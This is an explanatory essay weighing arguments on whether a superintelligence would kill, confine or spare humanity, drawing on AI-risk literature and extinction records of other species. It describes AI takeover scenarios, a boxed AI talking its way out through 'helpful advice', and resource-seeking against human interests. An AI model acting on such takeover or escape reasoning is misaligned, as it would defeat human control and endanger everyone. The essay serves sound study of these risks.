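# Would a Superintelligence Spare or Exterminate Humanity? The Arguments on Both Sides

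## What is being asked, and what would count as being spared?

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, from proving theorems to planning a war or persuading people. Many AI companies openly aim to build one, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Some people expect such a system to kill everyone. Others expect it to leave humanity alive, or doubt that anyone will build it. They disagree about both whether humans would survive and, if they did, whether they would be better or worse off than people are now.

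### The basic terms

Older writing uses other names for superintelligence. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965, and Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, used "transhuman intelligence" and "superhuman intelligence". Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, also distinguished a mind like ours that runs faster from a mind that thinks better thoughts. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would probably never arrive at a human insight.

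Definitions of superintelligence still vary, and the choice affects what has to be argued. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* defines it as AI that substantially surpasses humanity in every strategically relevant activity, including economic and military ones. Such a system could defeat us almost by definition. A weaker definition requires only that the system outthink each individual human. That system might still lose to eight billion people with armies and power switches, so anyone who starts from the weaker definition has to argue that it could defeat us.

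Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's goals match what its developers or users intend, and a system that lacks it is misaligned. An aligned system is not necessarily good, since one that faithfully served a dictator would be aligned with him. Alignment is hard to achieve because an automated training process adjusts billions of numbers in the system until its behaviour looks right, and nobody knows how to set those numbers by hand to give it a chosen goal.

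A takeover happens when AI systems seize effectively all power against human wishes. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an essay on how many people would die in such an event, does not count it as a takeover when AI systems gain power by trading with humans and mostly keeping their side of the bargain. Much of the dispute is about what AI systems would do with humans after a takeover, which the takeover itself does not determine.

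The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named, is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates the idea by noting that two excellent predictors will make much the same predictions, while two minds that are excellent at getting what they want may want quite different things. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, so it does not establish which goals a real system would have.

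### What the word "doom" runs together

People in this debate often ask each other for their "p(doom)", the probability they assign to AI ending in disaster. "Doom" covers several outcomes that would be very different for the people living through them.

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) define failing to survive broadly. Their definition includes the death of everyone, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so deep that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It excludes mere loss of political control, where AI systems govern but people still run their own lives. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* covers narrower events, and counts an outcome as "extinction" only if a takeover causes every human to be dead within 300 years.

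| Outcome | What happens to people | Extinction, in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*? | Survival, for Cappelen and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Every human dies | Yes | No |
| Mass death with survivors | Most people die and some remain | No | No, if numbers stay drastically low for thousands of years |
| A reserve, or life as uploaded minds | People live in a confined territory, or as digital copies of their brains | No, if uploaded people consent or would accept it on reflection | Doubtful for the reserve, because people may lose their autonomy |
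| Disempowerment in comfort | People live well but permanently lose any say over their future | No | Yes, if they keep a good deal of personal autonomy |
| Real benefit | People live better lives and keep a say | No | Yes |

Other papers divide the list differently. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses "omnicide" to mean the killing of all or almost all humans, which combines the top two rows. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes an "extinction doctrine" that also includes permanent disempowerment. Two people who quote different probabilities of doom may have different events in mind.

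Some outcomes don't fit well in any row. Vinge thought that extinction might not be the scariest possibility, and pointed to how humans treat animals. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* also allows for fates as bad as death or worse, and it counts people as dead if an AI rewires their brains without consent so that they approve of the new order. At the other end, the hope of benefit is a large part of why companies build these systems. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* gives the expectation of a much better world as its leading reason.

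Agreement on the facts does least to settle whether humanity was spared when people are kept in a reserve. Suppose a superintelligence takes control of the Earth, kills nobody, and moves everyone into one large territory. It supplies food and medicine but forbids people to leave, build computers, or take part in decisions about the world outside. One observer says the machine spared humanity, because it could have killed everyone and instead people are alive, raising children and writing songs. Another says that humanity as a species with a future is finished, and that what remains is a well-run zoo. They agree on everything that happened but disagree about what makes human survival worth having, so it is hard to see what further fact about the machine would settle the question.

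Cappelen and colleagues consider much the same case, a "wildlife refuge", and concede that on some definitions it does not fully count as survival. They are less gloomy about a related case in which people come to worship the AI, since religious people today do not think their lives are nightmarish.

It helps to define "sparing" as only leaving humans alive when the system could kill them. The second observer can then agree that the reserve counts as sparing and still call it a catastrophe.

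### The case for extinction, link by link

The usual argument that a superintelligence would exterminate humanity is a chain of four claims.

1. People build a superintelligence.
2. Its goals do not include human survival or welfare.
3. It can overpower humanity.
4. Nothing gives it a reason to leave humans alive.

If all four are true, humans die, whether the system sets out to kill them or does so as a side effect of something else. If any one is false, this particular argument fails. A sceptic can point out that even if each claim is likely, all four together may not be. If each were 80 percent likely given the ones before it, a figure chosen purely for illustration, the chance that all four are true would be only about 41 percent. Cappelen and colleagues put the burden on anyone who expects survival, who must have in mind some claim that is false, and they argue that each candidate has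 problems of its own. Both sides can accept the arithmetic and still disagree about how likely each claim is.

**Building it.** Some critics think that scientific barriers will stop AI short of superintelligence, or that the idea is confused because intelligence may be a bundle of separate abilities that can't be ranked on a single scale. Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI may be dangerous without superintelligence. Millions of roughly human-level systems could be enough if they ran large parts of the economy and controlled weapons. They add that technical obstacles may hold for decades, but their question covers a few thousand years. A worldwide ban would also prevent superintelligence from being built, but it is an odd objection to the argument, because people who want a ban mostly want it because they find the rest of the argument convincing.

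**Its goals.** Optimists about alignment say that developers will manage to train systems that care about people, and some philosophers hope that a sufficiently intelligent mind would come to care without training. *The problem* (2025), an introduction to the subject that MIRI first published, argues that most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for us, so not knowing its goals is no reason to think good and bad outcomes equally likely. That seems right, but the number of possible bad goals is a poor guide to which goals training tends to produce, since developers don't choose goals at random. Cappelen and colleagues accept that training isn't random but expect conflict anyway, because companies will want AI workers that promote one firm's success against another's, and the interests of firms already clash.

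One objection is that a superintelligence would lack the power to exterminate humanity, because humans could watch it, confine it, and switch it off when it misbehaved. Vinge answered the proposal of confinement by comparing the system to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of their own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free. The analogy illustrates the advantage of speed, but the escape also depends on the masters acting on the advice, and cautious masters might not. Cappelen and colleagues make a case that may be harder to answer. They argue that very powerful systems need extremely reliable safeguards, that every safeguard depends at some point on something fallible, and that a long run without accidents will encourage researchers to build even more powerful systems.

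**Its reasons to spare us.** A system that does not care about people might still leave them alone because killing them gains it almost nothing, because they are useful to trade with, or because someone else it deals with wants them alive. The main reply rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give reason for the same sub-goals, such as gaining resources and resisting interference. The word "indifference" causes much confusion here because writers use it differently. *AI Survival Stories* uses "AI indifference" for a system with no interest in destroying humanity, perhaps one absorbed in obscure mathematics, and treats it as something that would save us. In *But why would the AI kill us*, MIRI's Nate Soares argues that true indifference would kill us, because an AI that gave no weight to living things would use up what they live on. Properly, indifference means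 having no preference about whether humans survive. Whether that is fatal depends on what else the system wants and how much it would have to give up for humans to survive.

Breaking the chain would not show that superintelligence is safe. Nielsen (2025), in a talk on why experts disagree about the risk, argues that the basic danger is the power such systems confer and how easily people could then make dangerous technologies. A perfectly obedient machine would not reduce that danger. Critch and Tsimerman likewise allow that a state, an institution or a single person could use AI to commit omnicide, and that omnicide could happen without anyone intending it.

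### How the debate developed, and who is in it

*TASRA* (2023), a study of large-scale risks from AI, traces the worry to fiction by Samuel Butler in 1863 and Karel Čapek in 1920, and then to warnings by the computer scientists Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener. In 1965 Good explained how machines might come to surpass us. Designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine better than humans at all such work could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge doubted that it would be, and in 1993 he predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and listed human extinction among the possible results. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, developed the concern into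 a detailed argument. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and public figures, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A second statement, in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported that it had over 50,000 signatures.

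*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, had come out a month earlier. It argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, every human will die. The book follows the four links closely. Training produces goals that nobody chose and that are very unlikely to match human values. People would lose to such a system as they lose to the chess program Stockfish, unable to predict which moves would beat them. The system would have no special wish to harm anyone, but it would want the resources people need to live. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments must halt general AI development everywhere. Reviews were mixed.

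They represent those who think extinction is nearly certain if development continues. Kraus (2025), reviewing the book for *Lawfare*, recalls that Yudkowsky had already called survival "unattainable" in a 2022 post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, that announced a strategy of "death with dignity".

A second camp takes the risk seriously but rejects the claim that extinction is almost certain. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* says a takeover might kill a great many people, but finds it implausible that it would almost certainly kill everyone. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* agrees with the philosopher Will MacAskill in putting the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at a few percent.

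The sceptics are a looser group, and not all of them are optimistic about AI. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does to society now. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out another sceptical argument, which starts from the premise that AI threatens humanity's existence only where human frailties make this possible. Since there are other reasons to repair those frailties, the argument goes, few resources need to go specifically to takeover scenarios. That last step is open to doubt, because the repairs people would make for other reasons might not be the ones that stop a takeover. Amadori and colleagues describe a further group, whose "replacement doctrine" is that AI will take over much human work while civilisation carries on in recognisable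 form.

Their survey includes one more position, the "dominance doctrine," which fits none of these camps. Its adherents expect superintelligence within years and expect its makers to keep control of it. They fear instead that somebody else will build it first.

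## Does the human record with other species predict how we would be treated?

Humans are so far the only species to have become far more intelligent than all the others, so people often look at how we have treated other animals to guess how a superintelligence would treat us. A great many of those animals are extinct, which suggests we would fare badly. But the numbers vary enormously depending on which animals one counts, and it is not obvious which of them we should be compared to.

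### The gorilla problem and the second species argument

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, named the "gorilla problem" in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, in a passage reproduced in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally produced the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas' future now depends on what humans allow. Russell asks whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. His concern is loss of control, and humans have so far spared the gorillas they disempowered, so the example on its own is a weak argument for extinction.

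Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that our intelligence gives us power over other species and that we are going to build systems more intelligent than we are, so we face the problem of keeping power forever over things more powerful than ourselves. The writer Kevin Kelly and other critics deny that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale. In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory for strings of digits than we do. By Kelly's reasoning, humans are then not smarter than chimpanzees, but this does not make chimpanzees any safer from us.

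Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, set out the "second species" argument in his 2020 report *AGI safety from first principles*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.) Humans control the world more than any other species does because our intelligence lets us run complex societies and use advanced technology. If AI systems become better than us at those things and don't want to obey us, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

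Ngo thought this version too vague, so he broke it into four claims. They resemble the first three links of the argument for extinction, but they add that the systems will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, and they end with those systems in control of humanity's future. He argues only that there is a significant chance of all this unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it. The comparison with other species bears mainly on the last claim, about control. *AGI safety from first principles* bases the claims about goals on how training works, arguing that many training environments reward goal-directed behaviour and that existing tools are too crude to give a system goals as complicated as ours. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) likewise raises the gorilla problem only after assuming that the system has a goal almost every human would reject and that it resists correction.

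The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith prefers the example of chimpanzees. He argues that chimpanzees should have been careful about building humans, if they had had the choice, and that we should likewise be careful about building agents more intelligent than we are. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he calls this argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". In *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024), he still considers it the most succinct argument for AI risk, and reduces it to the premise that AGIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans and the conclusion "That's scary."

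One of his doubts is whether greater intelligence gives a species power over others. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled what happened to mice. A single human without tools or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Our control may have come from culture and technology that built up over generations, and even now it has limits, since nobody has managed to rid the continents of rats. A mental advantage seems to give one species power over another only if it is large enough or of a particular kind. A superintelligence that could do science and engineering better than we can would presumably have a large enough advantage.

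### The large mammals

The most severe losses were among the biggest animals. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues reviewed the evidence on land animals over roughly the last 50,000 years in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (2024). Of 57 species of plant-eating mammals weighing a tonne or more, only 11 survived to the year 1000, a loss of 81 percent. The extinct species include giant ground sloths, many relatives of the elephant and a giant marsupial. Small mammals, plants and invertebrates mostly survived. The losses were moderate in tropical Africa and southern Asia, worse in the Americas and nearly total in Australasia, and their timing varied widely by region.

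Svenning and colleagues conclude that humans were the main cause of the extinctions and find little support for climate as the cause. Diverse communities of large animals had been normal for at least 30 million years, through many changes in climate. The extinctions also fell most heavily on large species, which fits hunting, because large animals breed slowly and even a modest number of kills can exceed their births.

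Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, used genomes to estimate the past populations of 139 large mammal species that survive today. An animal carries two copies of most of its DNA, and researchers can use the pattern of differences between them to estimate how many animals were breeding at different times in the past. The study found that the populations of 91 percent of the species had declined, and that the decline became much steeper about 50,000 years ago.

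To test whether climate could explain this, Bergman and colleagues fitted a model of temperature and rainfall to the period from 742,000 to 100,000 years ago, then used it to predict the period that followed. Its predictions were good for the first 25,000 years and worse in each later stretch. The best of the 32 models they compared used only the arrival of humans, not climate. They estimate that the total number of large wild animals has fallen by more than 90% in 50,000 years. Five of the eight researchers also worked on the review by Svenning and colleagues, so the two papers' conclusions are not independent.

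The role of humans in the extinction of large animals is most disputed in North America. At least 37 genera of large animals, about 80 percent, had disappeared there by around 11,700 years ago. (A genus is a group of closely related species, such as lions and tigers.) Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021), in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, tested the explanations with radiocarbon dates, assuming that more dated bones from a period meant more animals and more dated hearths meant more people. Because each date is uncertain, they ran a regression on each of many possible sequences that fitted the dates. They found no relationship between the numbers of people and of large animals from 15,000 to 11,700 years ago, but they found that there were fewer animals when temperatures, as measured in Greenland ice, fell.

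This counts against the simplest account, in which a fast-growing population of hunters drove the animals to extinction as it spread across the continent. It is weaker evidence against any human involvement, because the test checks whether animals declined as human numbers rose. A small population that hunted slow-breeding animals for centuries might not produce that pattern. A purely climatic explanation also has to account for why so many kinds of animal survived earlier ice ages but died out in the one that coincided with people. The worldwide evidence favours a large human role, though North America is the least settled case.

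### Birds, and the last five hundred years

Bird bones are fragile and many extinct species have probably left none, so an accurate total for birds has to include an estimate of undiscovered extinctions. In *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves* (2023), Cooke, Sayol and colleagues modelled the known fossil extinctions across 69 island groups, accounting for each group's environment and how thoroughly scientists had searched it. They then calculated how many extinctions scientists would have found if they had studied every group as much as New Zealand.

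An estimated 1,430 bird species, about 12 percent of the total, have died out over roughly 126,000 years, with a likely range of 1,327 to 1,544. Scientists have no record of 55 percent of these lost species. The estimate is probably low because it leaves out any unrecorded extinctions on the continents or after written records began. The worst wave peaked around 1300, after people first reached New Zealand and islands across the eastern Pacific, when species were dying out at about 80 times the natural rate.

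Documented extinctions since 1500 are much fewer. The main records come from the Red List of threatened species, kept by the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN). vonHoldt, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving conservation*, give the IUCN total as about 927 species. Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, count 989 from IUCN data, or 0.6 percent of the approximately 163,000 species the IUCN had assessed.

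Wiens and Saban studied whole genera and found that 102 had died out since 1500, including 37 genera of birds and 21 of mammals, or 1.6 percent of the genera in each group. The share was below 0.2 percent among fish, amphibians, insects and plants. About three-quarters of the lost genera lived only on islands. The rate of loss was highest in the decades around 1900 and has fallen since, contrary to an earlier study of land vertebrates that had described such losses as rapidly accelerating.

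| Group | Period | Share lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant-eating land mammals of a tonne or more | Mostly the last 50,000 years | 81% of species | Svenning and colleagues |
| Large animals of North America | Up to about 11,700 years ago | About 80% of genera | Stewart and colleagues |
| Birds, with an estimate for undiscovered losses | About 126,000 years | About 12% of species | Cooke and colleagues |
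| Birds and mammals | Since 1500 | 1.6% of genera in each | Wiens and Saban |
| All species the IUCN has assessed | Since 1500 | About 0.6% of species | Wiens and Saban |

These figures differ because they measure different things. The lower ones start in 1500, when the mammoths and most of the vulnerable island birds were already extinct. A species that died out before anybody described it cannot appear on the Red List. Counting genera also hides many losses, because a genus survives as long as one of its species does. If people exterminated nine of the ten species in a genus, the count of extinct genera would not change.

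Greater care by people surely explains some of the slowdown in extinctions since about 1900, but perhaps not all of it. Cooke and colleagues describe how the rate can also fall because fragile species die out soon after people arrive somewhere, leaving only the hardy ones. They also point out that species can take centuries to die out after the damage is done. Forecasts they cite imply another 226 to 738 bird extinctions over the next few hundred years. The higher figure would bring the total to one bird species in six. According to Svenning and colleagues, nearly half of the living mammal species that weigh 10 kilograms or more are already at risk of extinction.

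To forecast our own fate from the table, we have to choose a reference class, the past cases we assume ours resembles. Humans are large mammals that breed slowly, which suggests the top row. But we are also numerous, live almost everywhere and eat almost anything, like the rats and crows that have done well alongside people. Depending on the choice, the answer ranges from about 80 percent to less than 1 percent, and we can't tell from the extinction figures which choice is right.

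### Animals that are useful to us

Extinction counts leave out the species that humans have made far more numerous. People slaughter about 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens, and farmed mammals outweigh wild land mammals many times over. Svenning and colleagues mention the Indian aurochs, a wild ox that survived only in domesticated form. Its descendants are in no danger of dying out, because people want their milk, meat and labour. But a species can survive without its members being treated well. Many farm animals live short lives in crowded sheds, and breeders have reshaped their bodies for our convenience.

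*The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney, 2025) uses the way humans both care for and exploit animals as a model for how a superintelligence might behave. People treat pets almost as persons and livestock as tools, and they experiment on laboratory animals while protecting them with ethical rules. The three IBM researchers propose a "Shepherd Test", which a system passes if it uses and controls weaker agents for its own ends, puts a high priority on its own survival, and cares for the weaker agents to a limited degree. It is odd to want a machine to pass this test, and the researchers are inconsistent about it, since they also write that a system that passed would avoid domesticating humans.

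The "parable of the bees" offers a more hopeful precedent, based on animals that are useful to us. It is a response to Bostrom's parable about sparrows who plan to raise an owl chick as their servant. In the bee parable, set in 10,000 BC, bee intellectuals worry about the growing abilities of humans. They are right that humans might one day destroy them, on purpose or by accident, but they overestimate the danger. Bees pollinate plants, so humans who understand pollination have a good reason to keep them alive. A superintelligence might similarly find people worth keeping, or even worth looking after. Species that are no use to us often do tolerably well too, either because avoiding them is easier than exterminating them, as with jellyfish, or because we rarely think about them, as with plankton.

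The parable comes with a further argument that better technology would make it easier to exterminate jellyfish, but also easier to avoid them or to deal with the occasional one that gets in the way. So greater power need not make extermination more likely. This is a fair point about deliberate extermination, but it does less to rule out accidental extermination, because the first people in Hawaii were not weighing the effort of killing its birds against the effort of avoiding them.

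The bees are also a favourable example. Usefulness protects a species only while nothing else does the job better. Working horses, for instance, were valuable until engines replaced them. A superintelligence that found us useful might also keep us the way we keep chickens.

### Animals we have rescued

Humans have also made some effort to save species that are of little use to them. Svenning and colleagues report that since the early 1960s, Europe's beaver and bison populations have each grown more than 160-fold, and its wolf population about 19-fold. They attribute this growth to greater public tolerance. The wolf is the most telling case because it competes with people for livestock and game.

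Biologists in North America brought back the black-footed ferret, whose numbers had collapsed after people destroyed the prairie dogs it eats and disease killed many of the rest. Experts presumed it extinct in 1979, but a small population turned up in 1981. According to vonHoldt and colleagues, a breeding programme that began with about seven founders has produced more than 11,000 young. Around 650 ferrets are alive now, in captivity and at a handful of wild sites, and they have little genetic diversity.

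Funding for imperilled species is modest and very unevenly spread. The US Fish and Wildlife Service had a budget of $3.7 billion in 2023, including roughly $1.2 billion for imperilled species. That $1.2 billion was less than one twenty-thousandth of US GDP. About half of it went to salmon and steelhead trout, 7 percent to mammals, and less than 1 percent to insects. Most imperilled species received under $1,000 towards their recovery. vonHoldt and colleagues, some of whom work for the biotechnology company Colossal Biosciences, use these figures to argue that such companies should play a larger part in conservation.

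People evidently do care about other species, and their concern gets results where they act on it. But the concern is weak, and it can easily leave a species out. A hopeful reader can answer that conservation budgets don't show everything people must give up to save a species. They often have to give up farmland, timber or grazing, which poor or hungry people could not easily do. A superintelligence might be able to spare us by giving up far less than we do when we spare a forest, in which case our failures with forest animals would be a poor guide to its behaviour.

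### Side effects, needs and design

Most extinctions caused by humans were side effects of something else that people wanted. The people who settled the Pacific islands cleared land for crops and hunted birds for meat, fat and feathers. Their pigs and dogs, and the rats that travelled with them, did much of the killing, among birds that had never faced such predators. Hardly anyone set out to exterminate a species of bird, and most of the settlers cannot have known that a particular bird lived on only one island. There are exceptions, such as the thylacine of Tasmania, which the colonial government paid people to kill.

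This part of the record supports those who worry about indifference. A powerful agent can destroy a weaker species without hating it or even noticing it. The agent also doesn't need to be everywhere at once. Cooke and colleagues note that even small human populations quickly devastated an island's birds.

But the people who did these things had evolved to need food for themselves and their children. A machine has no such need unless its goals create an equivalent one. It might want land and energy for other reasons, but the history of the moa is no evidence for that, because settlers killed moa for food.

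Carlsmith gives more weight to a different objection. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer the process that produced humans, whereas people will control many aspects of the process that produces AI systems. If gorillas could have chosen what humans would care about, they might be in a much better position today. Carlsmith does not think this settles the matter, because our control may not be good enough, and he finds the comparison between evolution and machine learning "somewhat sobering". Both select for behaviour that works, and the resulting motives may not be the ones anybody would have picked.

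No species has ever chosen the goals of the species that came to dominate it, so the record lacks the case that matters most. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants had somehow made humans do what ants want, as defined by the ants' own concepts, and writes a series of short memoirs in the voices of those humans.

In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters. They never study disease, because no ant could ask them to, and when the ants start dying in large numbers, the humans carry on with their tasks. In the second, the humans have more freedom but get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the nests to spear them. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards.

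Later memoirs describe possible safeguards. Humans limited to actions that ants would recognise can lead an infected ant away from the nest but cannot develop an antifungal drug. Humans who treat the anthill as sacred fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect it and never let any ant live in a slightly different one. In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, and decides to send some ants off at close to the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop faster.

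Conitzer concedes that the analogy fails in several ways. Ants could never have brought about the scenario it describes, and humans and ants both evolved, whereas we make AI. He also doubts that alignment researchers usually have in mind a system as far above us as we are above ants. If the gap were smaller, people could follow what the system was doing, with effort and help, and could object to it. People can also say much more about what they want than ants can. The thought experiment is therefore strongest when the gap is very large, and in that case it weakens the reassurance in Carlsmith's objection. Humans who had successfully shaped a superintelligence's goals might still die, or live under arrangements they would have rejected if they could have understood them.

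### Power and motive

The record is good evidence of what a large advantage in power makes possible. Small groups with stone tools and canoes wiped out long-established island species, mostly without trying to, and the animals could not stop them. If a superintelligence had a comparable advantage over us, it would be rash to assume we could resist.

We can learn much less about motive from the record. One species was responsible for almost all of the 1,430 bird extinctions, so we have a sample of one for how dominant minds treat weaker ones. Even that species has not behaved consistently. Europeans hunted wolves close to extinction and now protect them, with the same kind of brain but different wealth, laws and opinions of wolves. If human motives can shift that far while human intelligence stays the same, then we can infer little from a mind's high intelligence about whether it would leave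 us alone.

Conquests of one human society by another are a second reference class, and they suggest a somewhat different outcome. The winners usually had better weapons or organisation but no advantage in natural intelligence, so one group can overpower another without a gap in intelligence like the one between us and gorillas. Conquerors destroyed some peoples completely, but more often the conquered lost their land and self-government and survived as a people, which is closer to disempowerment than to extinction. The death toll could still be enormous. The native population of the Americas fell by well over half after 1492, and a leading cause was disease that Europeans mostly spread unintentionally, much as the settlers of the Pacific carried rats.

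The survival of conquered peoples may offer little comfort. Conquerors wanted workers, taxpayers and converts, they married into the peoples they had defeated, and some came to feel ashamed. A superintelligence might not need human labour or share human feelings. Many conquered peoples also eventually regained their independence because empires weaken and their rulers die, but a superintelligence might not weaken or die.

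## Do past fears about dangerous technologies tell us anything?

People who think a superintelligence would kill us can point to what humans did to other species, but sceptics also have a precedent. For about a century, educated people have kept predicting that some new technology was about to destroy civilisation, and it hasn't happened. Many of them were intelligent and sincere, and most could describe how the disaster would happen, much as those who fear superintelligence can now. If such arguments have repeatedly convinced clever people of something false, we shouldn't be too impressed when another one sounds convincing.

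James Lewis argues in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Washington foreign-policy think tank CSIS, that AI is "the latest in a series of panics", all of them wrong. But the cases are not similar enough to support this argument.

### What people feared, and what happened

The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who campaigned against nuclear weapons, told a London rally in October 1961 that his listeners would be lucky if any of them were alive in a year. When Playboy's interviewer reminded him of this in *Bertrand Russell* (1963), he answered that everyone had been lucky. He thought humanity might well be extinct by the end of the century, and put the odds at "about three to one against survival".

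Russell gave survival a 25 percent chance. Suppose a more optimistic forecaster had given it 99 percent. Survival was about four times as likely on the optimistic view, so it should raise our trust in that forecaster, relative to Russell, by a factor of about four. That is some evidence against Russell's odds, but a single outcome can't show that they were foolish.

The biologist Paul Ehrlich did much worse. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), as Smithsonian Magazine recounts, he wrote that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death." Famines killed far fewer, largely because new varieties of wheat and rice gave farmers much higher yields. Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026), a hostile piece written just after Ehrlich's death, puts famine deaths in the 2010s at 1.1 million. Ehrlich had written that the deaths would come "in spite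 of any crash programs embarked upon now", so his defenders can't say that his warning averted the disaster. He also predicted a collapse in biodiversity, according to *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026) in *Nature*. That forecast has held up better, given how many large mammals are now at risk.

The millennium bug, or Y2K, was a real fault in many computer programs, which stored the year as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Some people expected power cuts, plane crashes and even accidental missile launches, but very little went wrong. By then programmers had been making repairs for more than a decade, and governments had spent billions. Countries that did much less, such as Italy, also had few problems, so some of the work was probably unnecessary. It is hard to say whether the warnings were wrong.

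The nanotechnology that frightened people was machines built atom by atom. The popular fear was "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves until they have consumed everything alive. Yudkowsky, then about twenty, worried more about war. In March 1999 he wrote to a futurist mailing list that humanity had "no more than a 30% chance of making it", and that the most realistic date for a nanotechnological war was before 2015. den Otter (1999) quoted the message in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* and replied that Yudkowsky overrated nanotechnology, "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", and underrated the danger from minds far beyond ours. A message to the list that August, *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, described the threat as "deliberately developed weapons" rather than goo.

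*On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, a 2022 post, treats this forecast as evidence about Yudkowsky's judgement. It also says that in 2001 he apparently expected his own small team to build an AI beyond human level, probably around 2008 or 2010. The post acknowledges deliberately choosing bad examples, and Yudkowsky has long since disowned what he wrote before 2002. These forecasts seem to be fair evidence against his confidence about dates and probabilities. They count for much less against his argument about superintelligence, because people who never worried about nanotechnology also accept it.

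The nanotechnology scare also gave people a reason to hurry towards superintelligence. Yudkowsky wanted it to arrive before nanotechnology weapons did. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, named both technologies as dangers. A passage he wrote that year, reproduced in the satirical post *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, recommends getting superintelligence early because it would reduce other risks. A false alarm can therefore do harm by making another dangerous technology look like the remedy.

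### A fear that physicists checked

Sceptics often add the story that the physicists who built the first atomic bomb feared it would set fire to the atmosphere. It doesn't really belong with the other examples, because the physicists calculated whether a disaster was possible rather than predicting one.

A fusion reaction can spread through air only if the burning region gains energy faster than it loses it. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the 1946 report on the problem, which found that the energy radiated away exceeds the energy gained at any temperature. The report used assumptions that exaggerated the danger, for instance about how readily nitrogen nuclei react, but it still ended by calling for further work.

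Arthur Compton, a leader of the atomic bomb project, reportedly said later that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* questions whether any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. The physics gave strong reasons to think the reaction would not spread, but no measured probability that it would.

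There is also a chance that the calculation itself is wrong, a problem that *Probing the Improbable* (2008) examines. Write X for the disaster and A for the claim that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

As an invented example, suppose the argument puts the risk at one in a billion, but one such argument in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and in those cases the true risk is one in a thousand. The chance of a mistake then adds a risk of about one in a million, a thousand times the official figure. Weapons designers at Los Alamos made a mistake of this kind in 1954. They expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield between 4 and 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died.

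The physicists were right about the atmosphere, but their colleagues were badly wrong about a bomb eight years later. Nobody has an equation for superintelligence, like the one for burning air, that could settle the matter either way.

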